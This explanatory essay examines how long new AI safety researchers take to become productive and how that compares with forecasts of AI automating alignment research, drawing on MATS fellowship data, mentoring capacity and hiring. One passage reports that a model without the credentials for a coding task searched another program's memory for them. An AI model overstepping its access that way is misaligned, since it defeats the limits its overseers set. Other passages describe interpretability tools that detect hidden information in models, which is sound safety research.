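# Training time for new AI safety researchers when AI may soon automate the research

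## What is the training lag, and why does it matter if AI automates research?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers dangers such as deliberate misuse. Some alignment researchers do theoretical work, such as proving theorems or reasoning about how systems that do not yet exist would behave. Most of the jobs are empirical and involve experiments on current models. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists empirical topics including interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), tests for dangerous capabilities, and control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is unsafe. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce the gravest risks from AI.

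A newcomer to empirical safety research mostly writes code. Someone more senior supplies the question, for instance whether a model that refuses dangerous requests still refuses them after further training on harmless text. The newcomer builds the test, runs it on several models, checks the result for bugs and writes it up. *Execution work* is coding, running and analysing experiments whose question is already set. The senior person brings *research taste*, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and whether to believe a result.

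New AI safety researchers need several months to several years of training, depending on what they already know and how much expertise they want. Meanwhile, AI companies are building systems that do more and more research themselves. If those systems take over much of alignment research within a few years, some people who enter the field now could finish training too late to contribute much.

The *training lag* is the time from a person's decision to enter AI safety research to the point where they do productive work. It includes time spent on applications and rejections as well as study. Someone is *productive* here if others use their research and it is worth more than the mentoring time it takes. A student who publishes a decent paper is still not productive in this sense if the supervisor would have done more good by spending the mentoring time on something else.

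### Three levels of productivity

A *supervised* contributor carries out projects that someone else designed. As a rough test for its research engineer role, Google DeepMind's safety team once asked whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours, a test that 80,000 Hours repeats. A strong software engineer may already pass it, or come close, when they decide to switch fields.

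An *independent* researcher can take a question to a trustworthy result with only occasional advice. The term refers here to skill rather than employment, since many people who work alone on grants are called "independent researchers" but still need a mentor.

A *research lead* chooses the questions and directs the work of others. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, describe the lead as someone who "generates (and filters) research ideas and determines how to respond to results". They estimate that this skill takes around five years to acquire, because people learn to judge ideas by seeing how they turn out. Testing one idea empirically can easily take six months, so someone working alone gets feedback on two ideas a year. An experienced mentor can often tell at once how promising an idea is, which raises the rate to one idea a week. The learner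 still has to work on a variety of projects, because being an "ideas person" without doing hands-on work rarely succeeds in a technical field.

The training lag is several times as long for a lead as for a contributor. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns readers that they may need several years.

### Three degrees of automation

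The mildest degree is AI as an assistant. It drafts code, explains a paper or finds a bug, and a person directs each step.

At the next degree of automation, a person sets the question and the AI system builds the experiment, runs it and analyses the output. CORE-Bench tests part of this by giving a model a published study's code and data and asking it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. However, the model doesn't have to choose a question, and the code already exists. Anthropic has also described a possible future in which people still control the direction but AI does most of the work, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic places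 itself on that path, and that human code review has already become the bottleneck there.

At the last degree of automation, AI systems carry out the whole research cycle, from picking the question and running the experiments to judging the results and deciding what to try next.

*Substantial automation* is the point at which AI systems do most of the alignment research that a newly trained person would otherwise do, so its date depends on the person's role. Supervised contributors train fastest, but AI can also displace them first, at the second degree of automation, because they do execution work. A research lead keeps a distinct job until AI can run the whole cycle.

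Comparing a role's training time with the wrong stage of automation distorts the outlook. Comparing the five years it takes to train a lead with the date when AI writes most of the code makes the outlook too pessimistic, and comparing a contributor's few months with the date when AI runs the whole research cycle makes it too optimistic. Many leads also spend their first year or two as contributors, so if AI does the execution work, it takes over the work on which future leads now learn.

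### The argument, premise by premise

Stated baldly, the case against recruiting runs like this:

1. Training a new researcher takes years.
2. Substantial automation will come sooner than that.
3. Research that a person does after substantial automation is worth little.
4. So recruiting a new researcher now has little value.

**Training takes years.** One objection is that trainees do useful research along the way. 80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years but isn't purely a delay. A student with a good topic and a good mentor may do work as valuable as they would have done in a job, since the first couple of years of any career are largely spent learning the basics. Another objection is that nobody needs a PhD. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says the degree takes three to seven years, which it considers a serious drawback if AI timelines are short, and argues that demonstrated work counts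 far more than degrees in machine learning and AI safety. This argument applies better to research contributors than to research leads, because the vast majority of leads have PhDs, according to 80,000 Hours, although some rose from contributor roles without one.

**Substantial automation comes sooner.** The objection to this claim is that nobody knows whether it is true. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast how the automation of AI research and development will go. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) in an interview recorded in July that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away.

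*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback signals and depends more on engineering than on new insight. The post says this forecast rests on about a week's thought and a highly uncertain model. If it is right, human safety researchers will stay useful for longer than general forecasts of automation suggest, but they will be working at roughly their old pace while the systems they study improve ten times faster.

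People may still have important work to do once AI does most of the research, so the assumption that work after automation is worth little may be wrong. In *When do alignment researchers retire?*, Jordan Taylor (2024) suggested that people could supply data about human values, test systems for signs of misalignment, set the broad research agenda, or do technical work that the AI is weak at. Seth Herd replied that AI will pass through a period in which it is better than people at some cognitive tasks and worse at others, and that human alignment work will then be "at its most intense and most important". If so, a recruit who finishes training during that period would still be in time to help.

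Herd was offering a judgement without data, and the listed roles favour experience. Setting an agenda for many automated researchers is a lead's job, and someone two years into the field may not be ready for it. But the premise assumes that automated alignment research works. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith aims to distinguish the ways it could fail, and some of those failures would leave people with a lot of work.

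Recruiting someone now may be worthwhile even if they will probably finish training too late. A recruit with a 60% chance of finishing too late has a 40% chance of finishing in time, and what they would do in that case might justify the effort. The value of recruiting also depends on the alternatives. 80,000 Hours thinks that a person usually gains more impact from a path that suits them than they lose through delay. However, it wrote that while calling it plausible that hugely transformative AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s, and the tradeoff looks worse to somebody who expects it in three years.

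### Where the worry came from

Twelve years ago the same considerations led to the opposite conclusion. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that training and recruitment should come early and specialist research late. Research on a distant danger suffers from what he called nearsightedness, because the danger may turn out to be different from what researchers expected, or others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Skills and supporters hold their value better because people can apply them to whatever the problem turns out to be. He thought an extra hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later.

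That advice assumed that human-level AI was decades away. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. With 25 years or more left, five years of training would be a small delay.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) reports that the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level) to about five, all within a five-year window. Over the same period, AI companies began to plan for the automation of alignment research. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of a system aligned well enough to help solve "all other alignment problems". In the passage reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI's alignment plans*, the company expected its systems to "take over more and more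 of our alignment work" and eventually to conceive and develop better techniques than people had. AI progress could already be seen as setting a deadline for solving alignment, and the plan added a second deadline, after which the people working on the problem might no longer be useful.

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, an advice post for student organisers, argues that human safety researchers "will be largely obsolete" once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. "Fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field, is therefore "on a deadline". The post advises organisers to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years, and to steer technically skilled students who cannot contribute within three years towards AI governance, the work on laws and policy.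 The lag is longer for organisers than for their recruits, because organisers have to build a programme and find students before training begins.

The post recommends that groups line up successors, partly because timelines "could be longer than you think", but it does not tell them to close. A commenter questioned its preference for graduate students, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have historically produced some of the best work and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year window. The organiser found that encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve.

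A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over when substantial automation, or another stated milestone, will arrive. People call timelines short when most of the probability lies within about five years. The post gives the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for the remote-jobs milestone. It puts 19% on 2025, 19% on 2026 and 12% on 2027, which makes 2027 the median. It puts 62% in total on the years 2025 to 2029, so by Kokotajlo's numbers a student starting a five-year training at the beginning of 2025 had a 38% chance of finishing before the milestone, even though the median falls before the training ends. Doing the same calculation for every future date, with substantial automation as the milestone, gives a *survival curve*, which shows the probability that substantial automation has not yet happened by each date.

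Kokotajlo's dates have moved later since then. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median is now 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it takes until after 2050. Ord's own distribution is broader still. He gives only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If alignment research were automated at the same time, a trainee who needs five years would have about an 80% chance of finishing first. That figure is probably too high, because alignment research may well be automated earlier.

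## How long does it take to become a productive AI safety researcher?

Training to become a research lead takes five years, but trainees can start supervised work much sooner. Someone who can already program may finish a first paper about six months after starting to learn full-time, although most of the evidence for that pace comes from one fellowship that rejects nearly all applicants.

### Learning the basics

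The most detailed timetable for beginners covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Neel Nanda, a researcher who mentors newcomers to the field, sets it out in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He allows at most a month for the basics, during which the learner writes a small language model from scratch, gets used to the standard software and practises a few core techniques. These include activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the learner works in sprints of a week or two and drops each project at the end of its sprint unless it looks promising.

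On this schedule, a beginner who already knows some Python and machine learning is ready for a serious project after about two months. Nanda considers the field it covers unusually easy to learn alone, because there are plenty of tutorials, the experiments don't need much computing power and the results come back quickly. In research where a single experiment can mean weeks of training a model, a newcomer gets far fewer attempts in the same two months.

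An undergraduate who has never trained a model probably needs a course or two before starting Nanda's month. A software engineer needs only a short introduction to machine learning, and someone with a machine-learning PhD can skip most of the month.

People also spend months hesitating before they start, which adds to the training lag even though no curriculum includes it. Nanda describes academics who spend months reading papers before they write any code. When a recent graduate asked him how long to spend choosing a research area, he recommended trying some of the basics instead, and said that many complete beginners who apply to work with him do a small project in a weekend.

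### From a first project to a first publication

Most of the data on the next stage come from MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers. Fellows do research full-time and typically see their mentor once a week. Nanda reports that his fellows who are totally new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference in a few months. They may have plenty of other experience, though, and such fellowships also attract people in mid-career, including a handful of professors.

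Fellows across the whole programme tend to be slower. In 2024 the main programme lasted ten weeks, and fellows could then apply for a four-month extension. In its retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension, MATS reported that fellows generally felt they had only started to build momentum after ten weeks and were far from publishable results. The extension gave them time to finish, and about 75% of those who took it published something, although MATS counted forum posts and code as well as papers. It is unclear how many got through peer review, because the retrospective gives conflicting figures. Its summary says that 57% of those who published, or about 43% of everyone in the extension, had work accepted at a conference, while the main text says that 57% of the whole group had a peer-reviewed paper.

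Five months after the extension ended, and nearly a year after starting at MATS, 61% of these people were working full-time on AI safety. Another 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had not found a job. Few had moved into a permanent research post. A third were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing a PhD.

For summer 2026, MATS advertised a 12-week programme and an extension of six to twelve months, which about 75% of fellows take up. The usual stay has therefore grown from around six months to between nine and fifteen. Perhaps six months was too short to learn the work, but fellows may also stay because the extension is fully funded and they enjoy the research.

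A later alumni survey suggests that a good part of fellows' published output comes well after the first few months. MATS ran the survey in the third quarter of 2025, and an unsigned analysis of it sorts 106 former fellows by cohort. About 36% of the 33 people in the eighth cohort, the newest at the time, had published something, while the figure for the 73 people in earlier cohorts works out to 77%. For papers at top conferences, the shares were about 18% and 40%. The newest fellows had had less time to publish. The groups behind the averages are small, with between 4 and 20 people in each.

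An older survey, run by MATS in the first half of 2024, followed people for longer. It received responses from 72 alumni, 46% of the participants in the first four MATS programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of these respondents, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Almost half (49%) were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research "independently", which refers to their employment rather than their skill. In a recruitment notice for its 2026 programme, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

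Researchers who publish are productive only if others use their work and it is worth at least as much as the mentors' time. There is decent evidence that others use the better work. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its fellows, with over 7,400 citations in total, and at least 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each (an h-index of 37). But fellows wrote these papers with other researchers, so the citations do not measure what the fellows themselves added.

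The time a mentor spends is easier to estimate. At an hour a week, a 12-week fellowship and a six-month extension take about 38 hours, plus any time spent reading drafts. Few senior researchers could write a good paper in one working week, so the mentoring was probably worth the time if the fellow's first paper is good, but probably not if the fellow's only output is a forum post that nobody builds on.

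### Why programme figures make training look short

Many MATS fellows have years of training before they start the ten-week program. In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a PhD and another 40% had a master's degree. Some were partway through a PhD. One was back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project, and another was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic.

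Admission also favours people who can already do research. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and MATS made around 120 offers, or about one for every 18 applicants. According to the analysis of MATS's selection process, research skills made up 50% of the score for applicants for empirical work, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS then reduced the research score by 15% for applicants whose experience was in a field adjacent to their chosen topic and by 40% for those from a distant field, so an outstanding researcher from a distant field could earn at most 30 of the 50 points for research skills. The outcome figures come from earlier cohorts, in which each mentor selected applicants in their own way, but those mentors had the same reasons to prefer applicants with experience.

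The extension selected among the fellows again, accepting 36 of the 50 who applied. To get in, they needed their mentor's endorsement, their own funding and a strong research plan.

Finally, many people did not answer the surveys. MATS heard from only 18 of the 36 extension fellows in its follow-up, so the 61% who were working full-time on AI safety amounts to 11 people. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 18 were doing so, to 81%, if all of them were. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published, but the share of all alumni would be only about 31% if nobody who skipped the survey had. The true share is surely higher than 31%, but it is probably below 68%, because people with little to report tend to skip questionnaires.

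Neither survey compares fellows with similar people who did not get in. The 2024 MATS survey did ask alumni what would have happened without the programme, but their answers are guesses, and most of them liked the programme. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Another 10% said the fellowship had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. One person who had left a job as a machine-learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying there.

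MATS published these shares only for all its alumni together, so we can't tell from them whether people with PhDs got results sooner than people with bachelor's degrees. What each group still has to learn gives some indication. Fellows in the MATS extension struggled more with research methods and the details of machine-learning code than with basic programming. A software engineer already knows basic programming, and may also have the three to five years of engineering experience that fellows believed the top AI companies require. Someone with a machine-learning PhD has completed research projects and mainly needs to learn to judge which results matter for safety, and Gleave and colleagues warn that an ordinary PhD teaches very little about that. An undergraduate has to learn programming, machine-learning code and research methods, as well as how to judge which results matter for safety.

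A reasonable guess is that a PhD holder with a mentor needs a few months to publish a first piece of safety research, a software engineer six months to a year, and an undergraduate more than a year of full-time work. Some undergraduates will be much faster.

### A fellowship project that reached a frontier model

Part of the evidence for a short lag is that an AI company took up some fellows' work, such as Activation Oracles, almost at once.

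As a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what it is computing. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of fairly simple tasks, such as guessing the words that came before or after a stretch of activations. They then tested whether an oracle could reveal things that another model had learned to hide.

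In one test, the other model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On three of four such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best existing method of any kind. Training an oracle for one of the smaller models took ten hours on a single high-end chip, which a fellowship can easily afford.

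Adam Karvonen did this work as a MATS fellow. He led the project, built the training code, ran most of the experiments and wrote the first draft. The paper came out in December 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The card's methods include a tool that turns the model's activations into short descriptions. In one episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task and searched another program's memory for them. The tool's descriptions of what the model was doing included "a secret exfiltration mechanism".

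*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, a forum post, concludes that the right technique might reach the most advanced models within weeks of publication. The post says that Anthropic based its tool on the paper, but the card supports a weaker link. Anthropic also used to call its tool an "activation oracle", and had already used it on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It later renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" because it trains the tool differently, without the labelled questions and answers that Karvonen's team used. The card cites the paper to explain that difference, not as the source of the tool. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic and one of them co-supervised the project, so people at the company knew about the method before it was public. A fellow without such colleagues would probably have waited longer for anyone there to pick up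 the work.

The example is better evidence of how fast good work spreads than of how fast people learn. Less than four months passed between the paper and the card, but that doesn't count whatever Karvonen learned before and during the fellowship. It is also an unusual success among the more than 450 researchers who have been through MATS, which is why people cite it.

Even so, it is a good example of productive work at the supervised level. Two senior researchers, Owain Evans and Samuel Marks, guided Karvonen's project. The work was useful to others even though it needed correction, and follow-up research arrived within six months. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the method and identifies flaws in the first oracles' training data. It also warns that the oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can answer many questions by reconstructing the original text from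 the activations, which reveals nothing beyond that text. Karvonen's team had already acknowledged that their oracles often guess wrong and give no indication of uncertainty.

### Why independence and leadership take longer

A fellow who can finish a project with weekly help may be far from working without it. The evidence on how long that takes is mostly advice. Gleave and colleagues suggest that PhD students begin with other people's ideas and switch to working mainly on their own after the first year or two, depending on their starting experience. Someone who has worked as a research engineer may have enough skill to skip part of this apprenticeship.

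Learning to lead research takes longer because a lead has to know which ideas are worth testing, and someone working alone completes only a couple of tests a year. A mentor can give an opinion on ideas every week. Mentors can be wrong, so each opinion is less reliable than a finished experiment, but having about 25 times as many makes up for a good deal of error.

Gleave and colleagues think a good PhD provides this better than the alternatives. The student has funding and a fair amount of freedom for three to five years, long enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas. The adviser wants the student to succeed, because universities judge advisers partly by how their students do. A research engineer at a company learns to build experiments faster than a PhD student, but often can't choose the question and so gets little practice at choosing. People who work alone choose their own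 questions, but may spend months on a bad one because nobody warned them. Gleave and colleagues say most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

All of this is an experienced researcher's judgement, not a measurement. Gleave did a PhD at Berkeley and enjoyed it. Most leads seem to have PhDs, but that could be because PhDs train leads well, because companies prefer to promote people with PhDs, or because people who would have become leads anyway tend to do PhDs first.

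Some people also take on a lead's duties in less than five years. According to MATS, 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. One person from the first four programmes told MATS in 2024 that they were building a team and mentoring others, at most about two and a half years after their fellowship began. These people may have already had years of research experience, and founding an organisation does not prove good research judgement. Gleave and colleagues complain that junior researchers staff many safety non-profits and may not be able to mentor others well, which implies that some people lead too early.

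A PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work, but does little to help them judge whether the result would make AI safer. Students whose department has nobody interested in safety have to learn this judgement elsewhere, through conferences, internships or time at a safety organisation, so five years may not be enough for them. Gleave and colleagues do not recommend a PhD for most roles in the field. Whether one is worth starting depends on both the quality of the training and the person's AI timelines.

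### How people acquire research taste

Nanda thinks research taste comes with experience and grows slowly because feedback is slow. A learner often finds out within minutes that their code has a bug, but may take months to find out that they chose a bad question. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or they tested it badly.

Nanda tells beginners to rely on someone else's research taste at first instead of trying to develop their own. They can take a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper, and spend their effort on the skills that improve quickly. Newcomers can be productive under supervision years before they could lead because the mentor has already made the decisions they can't yet make.

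Later, learners can practise taste directly. Nanda suggests spending an hour writing down at least twenty research ideas, then picking the best. He also recommends paraphrasing a mentor's reasoning back to them and asking for corrections. Gleave and colleagues advise students to predict what good researchers will think of an idea, and to consult as many of them as possible, because students learn more from the reasons for a judgement than from the judgement itself. Eventually the student starts to disagree with the adviser, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is on the way to becoming a lead.

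Nanda has noticed that new researchers often become convinced of a direction well before they can recognise a bad one. He thinks it can be good for them to pursue such an idea once or twice and discover that they were wrong. Two such mistakes take about a week if each project lasts a few days, but a year if each lasts six months.

It may be possible to learn some of this faster by copying researchers with a strong record. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* describes how Owain Evans's group seems to find its questions. The group either starts from odd behaviour in real models and investigates until it has a theory, or picks a particular danger and asks what would have to happen first. Evans also wants results clear enough to state in one or two sentences with few caveats. A newcomer can apply that standard straight away, but it is harder to know which odd behaviour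 deserves six months of work, and the post accepts that strong taste takes years to develop. Copying can also go wrong, as Nanda warns that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste.

The time it takes to train a lead therefore depends a lot on the field. Gleave and colleagues accept that working without a mentor may be only a modest handicap in mechanistic interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly. Five years could be too long an estimate there, and too short in areas where each idea takes a year to test or no experiment can settle the question.

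The table below measures full-time training from the day someone starts learning the basics, assuming they already know some programming and machine learning. It excludes time spent waiting for a mentor or a job.

| Stage | Time since starting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | About 1 month; less with a machine-learning PhD, more for an undergraduate who is new to programming | Weak: one mentor's advice, for a field that is unusually easy to learn alone |
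| First supervised project | Begins after about 2 months and ends after 4 to 5 | Moderate on how long programmes last, weak on how much people learn in them |
| First publishable result | 5 to 17 months | Moderate: several MATS surveys, but of carefully chosen fellows, and about half did not reply |
| Independent work | 1 to 2 years with regular supervision, and possibly longer without it | Weak: advice for PhD students |
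| Leading others | About 5 years, though some people lead sooner | Weak: expert judgement, with a few exceptions among MATS alumni |

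## How much of the delay comes from scarce mentors and jobs?

Newcomers who are ready for supervised research still have to find a supervisor, and even those accepted on their first attempt wait months to start. Applications for the autumn 2026 round of MATS closed on 7 June, and the programme began almost four months later, on 28 September. MATS is moving to three rounds a year, so anyone it rejects waits about four months for the next one. Someone who gets in on the second attempt spends about eight months between first applying and starting, while the fastest newcomers need only about five months to get from the basics to a publishable result. Applicants can study or try other fellowships in the meantime, so not all of that time is lost.

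*Mentor capacity* is the number of newcomers existing senior researchers can supervise well. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda planned to try out about 32 people online for five weeks, then take about eight of them for twelve weeks of research. If each fellow gets an hour a week, eight fellows take up a full working day of the mentor's week, not counting time spent reading drafts.

### A queue that grows while people learn faster

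A hypothetical field has 100 senior researchers, who can each supervise two newcomers at a time for six months. That makes 400 places a year, and at first there are 400 new applicants a year. The number of seniors then grows by 25% a year and the number of new applicants by 50%.

These rates are roughly realistic. Kidd (2025) wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year and applications to be a fellow even faster, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold.

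Suppose also that, with better teaching, people need three months of study before applying instead of six. Everyone who doesn't get a place keeps applying, and places go to whoever has waited longest.

| Year | New applicants | Places | Still waiting at year's end | Study before applying | Wait for the next person to join | Total time to reach a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 6 months | None | 6 months |
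| 1 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 5 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 900 | 625 | 375 | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 1,350 | 781 | 944 | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |

By year 3, people study for half as long but take two and a half times as long to reach a mentor. Studying faster gets them into the queue sooner but doesn't create more places with mentors.

Faster learning under a mentor would help, because it frees the mentor sooner for the next person. If each newcomer needed four months of supervision instead of six from year 1, there would be no queue until year 3. But fellows now stay at MATS longer than they used to. If mentors give fellows as much time in the extension as in the main programme, each mentor can take fewer new people a year.

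Mentors choose the applicants they think are strongest, not those who have waited longest. As a result, a few people hardly wait, while others never get a place and eventually give up.

### Applicants, places and posts

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for the sixth programme, in summer 2024, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Applications grew by about 37% a year, slower than in the example but faster than Kidd's figure for working researchers.

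MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 applicants for summer 2026, about a quarter of the pool, had applied before. Mentors put 15.2% of them on their ranked lists, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved since their first attempt, or weaker applicants may not have reapplied, but most who returned still didn't make a list. If their chance stayed at 15% for each attempt, only 39% would make one within three more attempts.

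Rejected applications also take time and discourage applicants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records 22 hours of work on a MATS application that ended without an offer, including 13 hours on questions from particular mentors. Much of the general application was reusable elsewhere. A commenter on the Pivotal fellowship's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* was already submitting as many applications as they had energy for. They found repeated rejection demotivating and got no feedback to learn from on most applications.

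It is less clear that a shortage of mentors explains the rejections. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that mentors ranked 189 people in summer 2026. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so mentors were prepared to consider more people than MATS had places for. But plenty of people were offering to mentor. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. The number of mentors also grew faster than the number of fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported 20 mentors and 63 fellows in the fifth programme, in winter 2023–24, while MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives 100 mentors and 120 fellows.

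MATS may therefore be short of mentors it considers good enough, or of the money and staff to host more fellows. Kidd mainly blames a shortage of training programmes and of people to found them. He calls his post "a lot of hot takes", and he helps run a training programme, so he has an interest in that answer.

Accepting more mentors could also lower the quality of the training. One commenter on Kidd's post thought MATS fellows had become worse with each recent cohort, and claimed that half of them could not explain by the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, pointing to rising mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and coding scores. The commenter answered that ratings might be rising because newer mentors mostly want machine-learning skill. They were partly measuring different things, and neither had ratings from the same mentors over time.

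Competition may have stopped getting worse. The MATS acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only applicants who completed every stage. The summer 2026 rate of 5.7% is between the two 2025 figures. One rough guess, in a reply on the Pivotal post, was that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed about the same for two years because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

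Adding fellowship places doesn't remove the queue if fellows can't find work afterwards. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, gives an expected total of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates from research fellowships in 2026. At Kidd's growth rate of 25% a year, the field would already need 8,000 researchers to add 2,000 posts in a year. Even a field of 3,000, ten times what 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022, would add only 750. Some posts open up when people leave, and some fellows return to a degree or an existing job, but there would still be far more fellows than posts.

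Zurek also found that many fellowships leave places unfilled, even though many accept under 3% of applicants. This could happen if programmes would rather leave a place empty than spend a mentor's time on a poor match. Zurek suspects programmes miss good people, because reviewers have little time for each application and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

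### Why employers hold out for experienced people

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 about who they needed and why they struggled to find them. John Teichman conducted the interviews and wrote up his impressions, so there are no counts of how many people held each view. MATS chose the organisations, which were mostly technical, with a few in governance. It also runs fellowships, so it benefits if employers value them.

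The interviewees said that money does not fix the shortage of mentors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, and an organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its seniors. Employers therefore want people who need hardly any supervision, can set a research agenda and will contribute straight away. Such people are research leads or close to it, but most people leave a fellowship as supervised contributors. If few employers will train them, not many will become seniors who could train others.

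A bad hire uses up supervision, so employers give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Someone who learns alone and publishes a good paper may still lack the evidence employers value most, so independent study does not fully avoid the wait for a mentor.

A fellowship can supply that evidence, but interviewees said three-month projects are often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted to observe candidates for longer. Some also proposed shorter, four-week work trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Such trials might shorten the search for a job but would leave little time to learn. A less demanding proposal was for every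 mentor to write a standard evaluation of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, so that the next employer has less to find out.

Some posts go unfilled for reasons other than a shortage of mentors. Some large organisations had senior staff with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. AI companies also tend to choose their own engineers for jobs building safety methods into products without making the models worse at other things. People can't learn that work outside the companies, and it usually requires years of industry experience, so a fellowship is poor preparation for it however good the mentor.

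### Does AI ease the shortage or make it worse?

So far there is more evidence that AI takes work from newcomers than that it frees mentors to supervise more of them, but most of that evidence is testimony.

In remarks that Willison (2026) published in February, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning professor, said he used to try out a new idea by putting together a clumsy test himself or asking a student to run something short. If the result looked promising, they investigated further. He said he can now get that first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a few days of computing time and no help from anyone else.

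The short test was good work for an apprentice because a beginner could finish it and the professor wanted the answer, which gave the student a reason to talk to him about what the result meant. A student who joins only after an idea has passed the test misses the failed ideas, which help develop research taste. However, Papailiopoulos did not say that he was taking fewer students or claim to know how research would change in the long run. If first answers take almost no effort to get, he may find more questions that deserve a student's time.

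The people MATS interviewed described something similar in engineering. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could recognise badly designed code and tell the AI how to fix it. Juniors often accepted what the AI produced, and someone then had to rewrite it. If that is typical, a junior with an AI assistant may take up more of a senior's time than before. Trials that compare juniors with and without AI help are better evidence on this than managers' impressions.

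Employers expected to need fewer juniors for execution work within two to five years. At the time of the interviews, they still preferred what MATS calls "iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. MATS said it had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up, but the predictions are still worth taking seriously because the people making them decide whom to hire. Someone who began two years of training at the time of the interviews could finish just as jobs for beginners become scarcer.

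The best-documented saving of mentors' time comes from admissions. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes how language models took over the first review from mentors for summer 2026. The models screened the applications and then scored them, and only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the mentors. In pairs of empirical research applicants where a mentor later ranked one and nobody ranked the other, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time. This is partly because applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor who could rank them. Among applicants who did reach a mentor, the figure was 68%.

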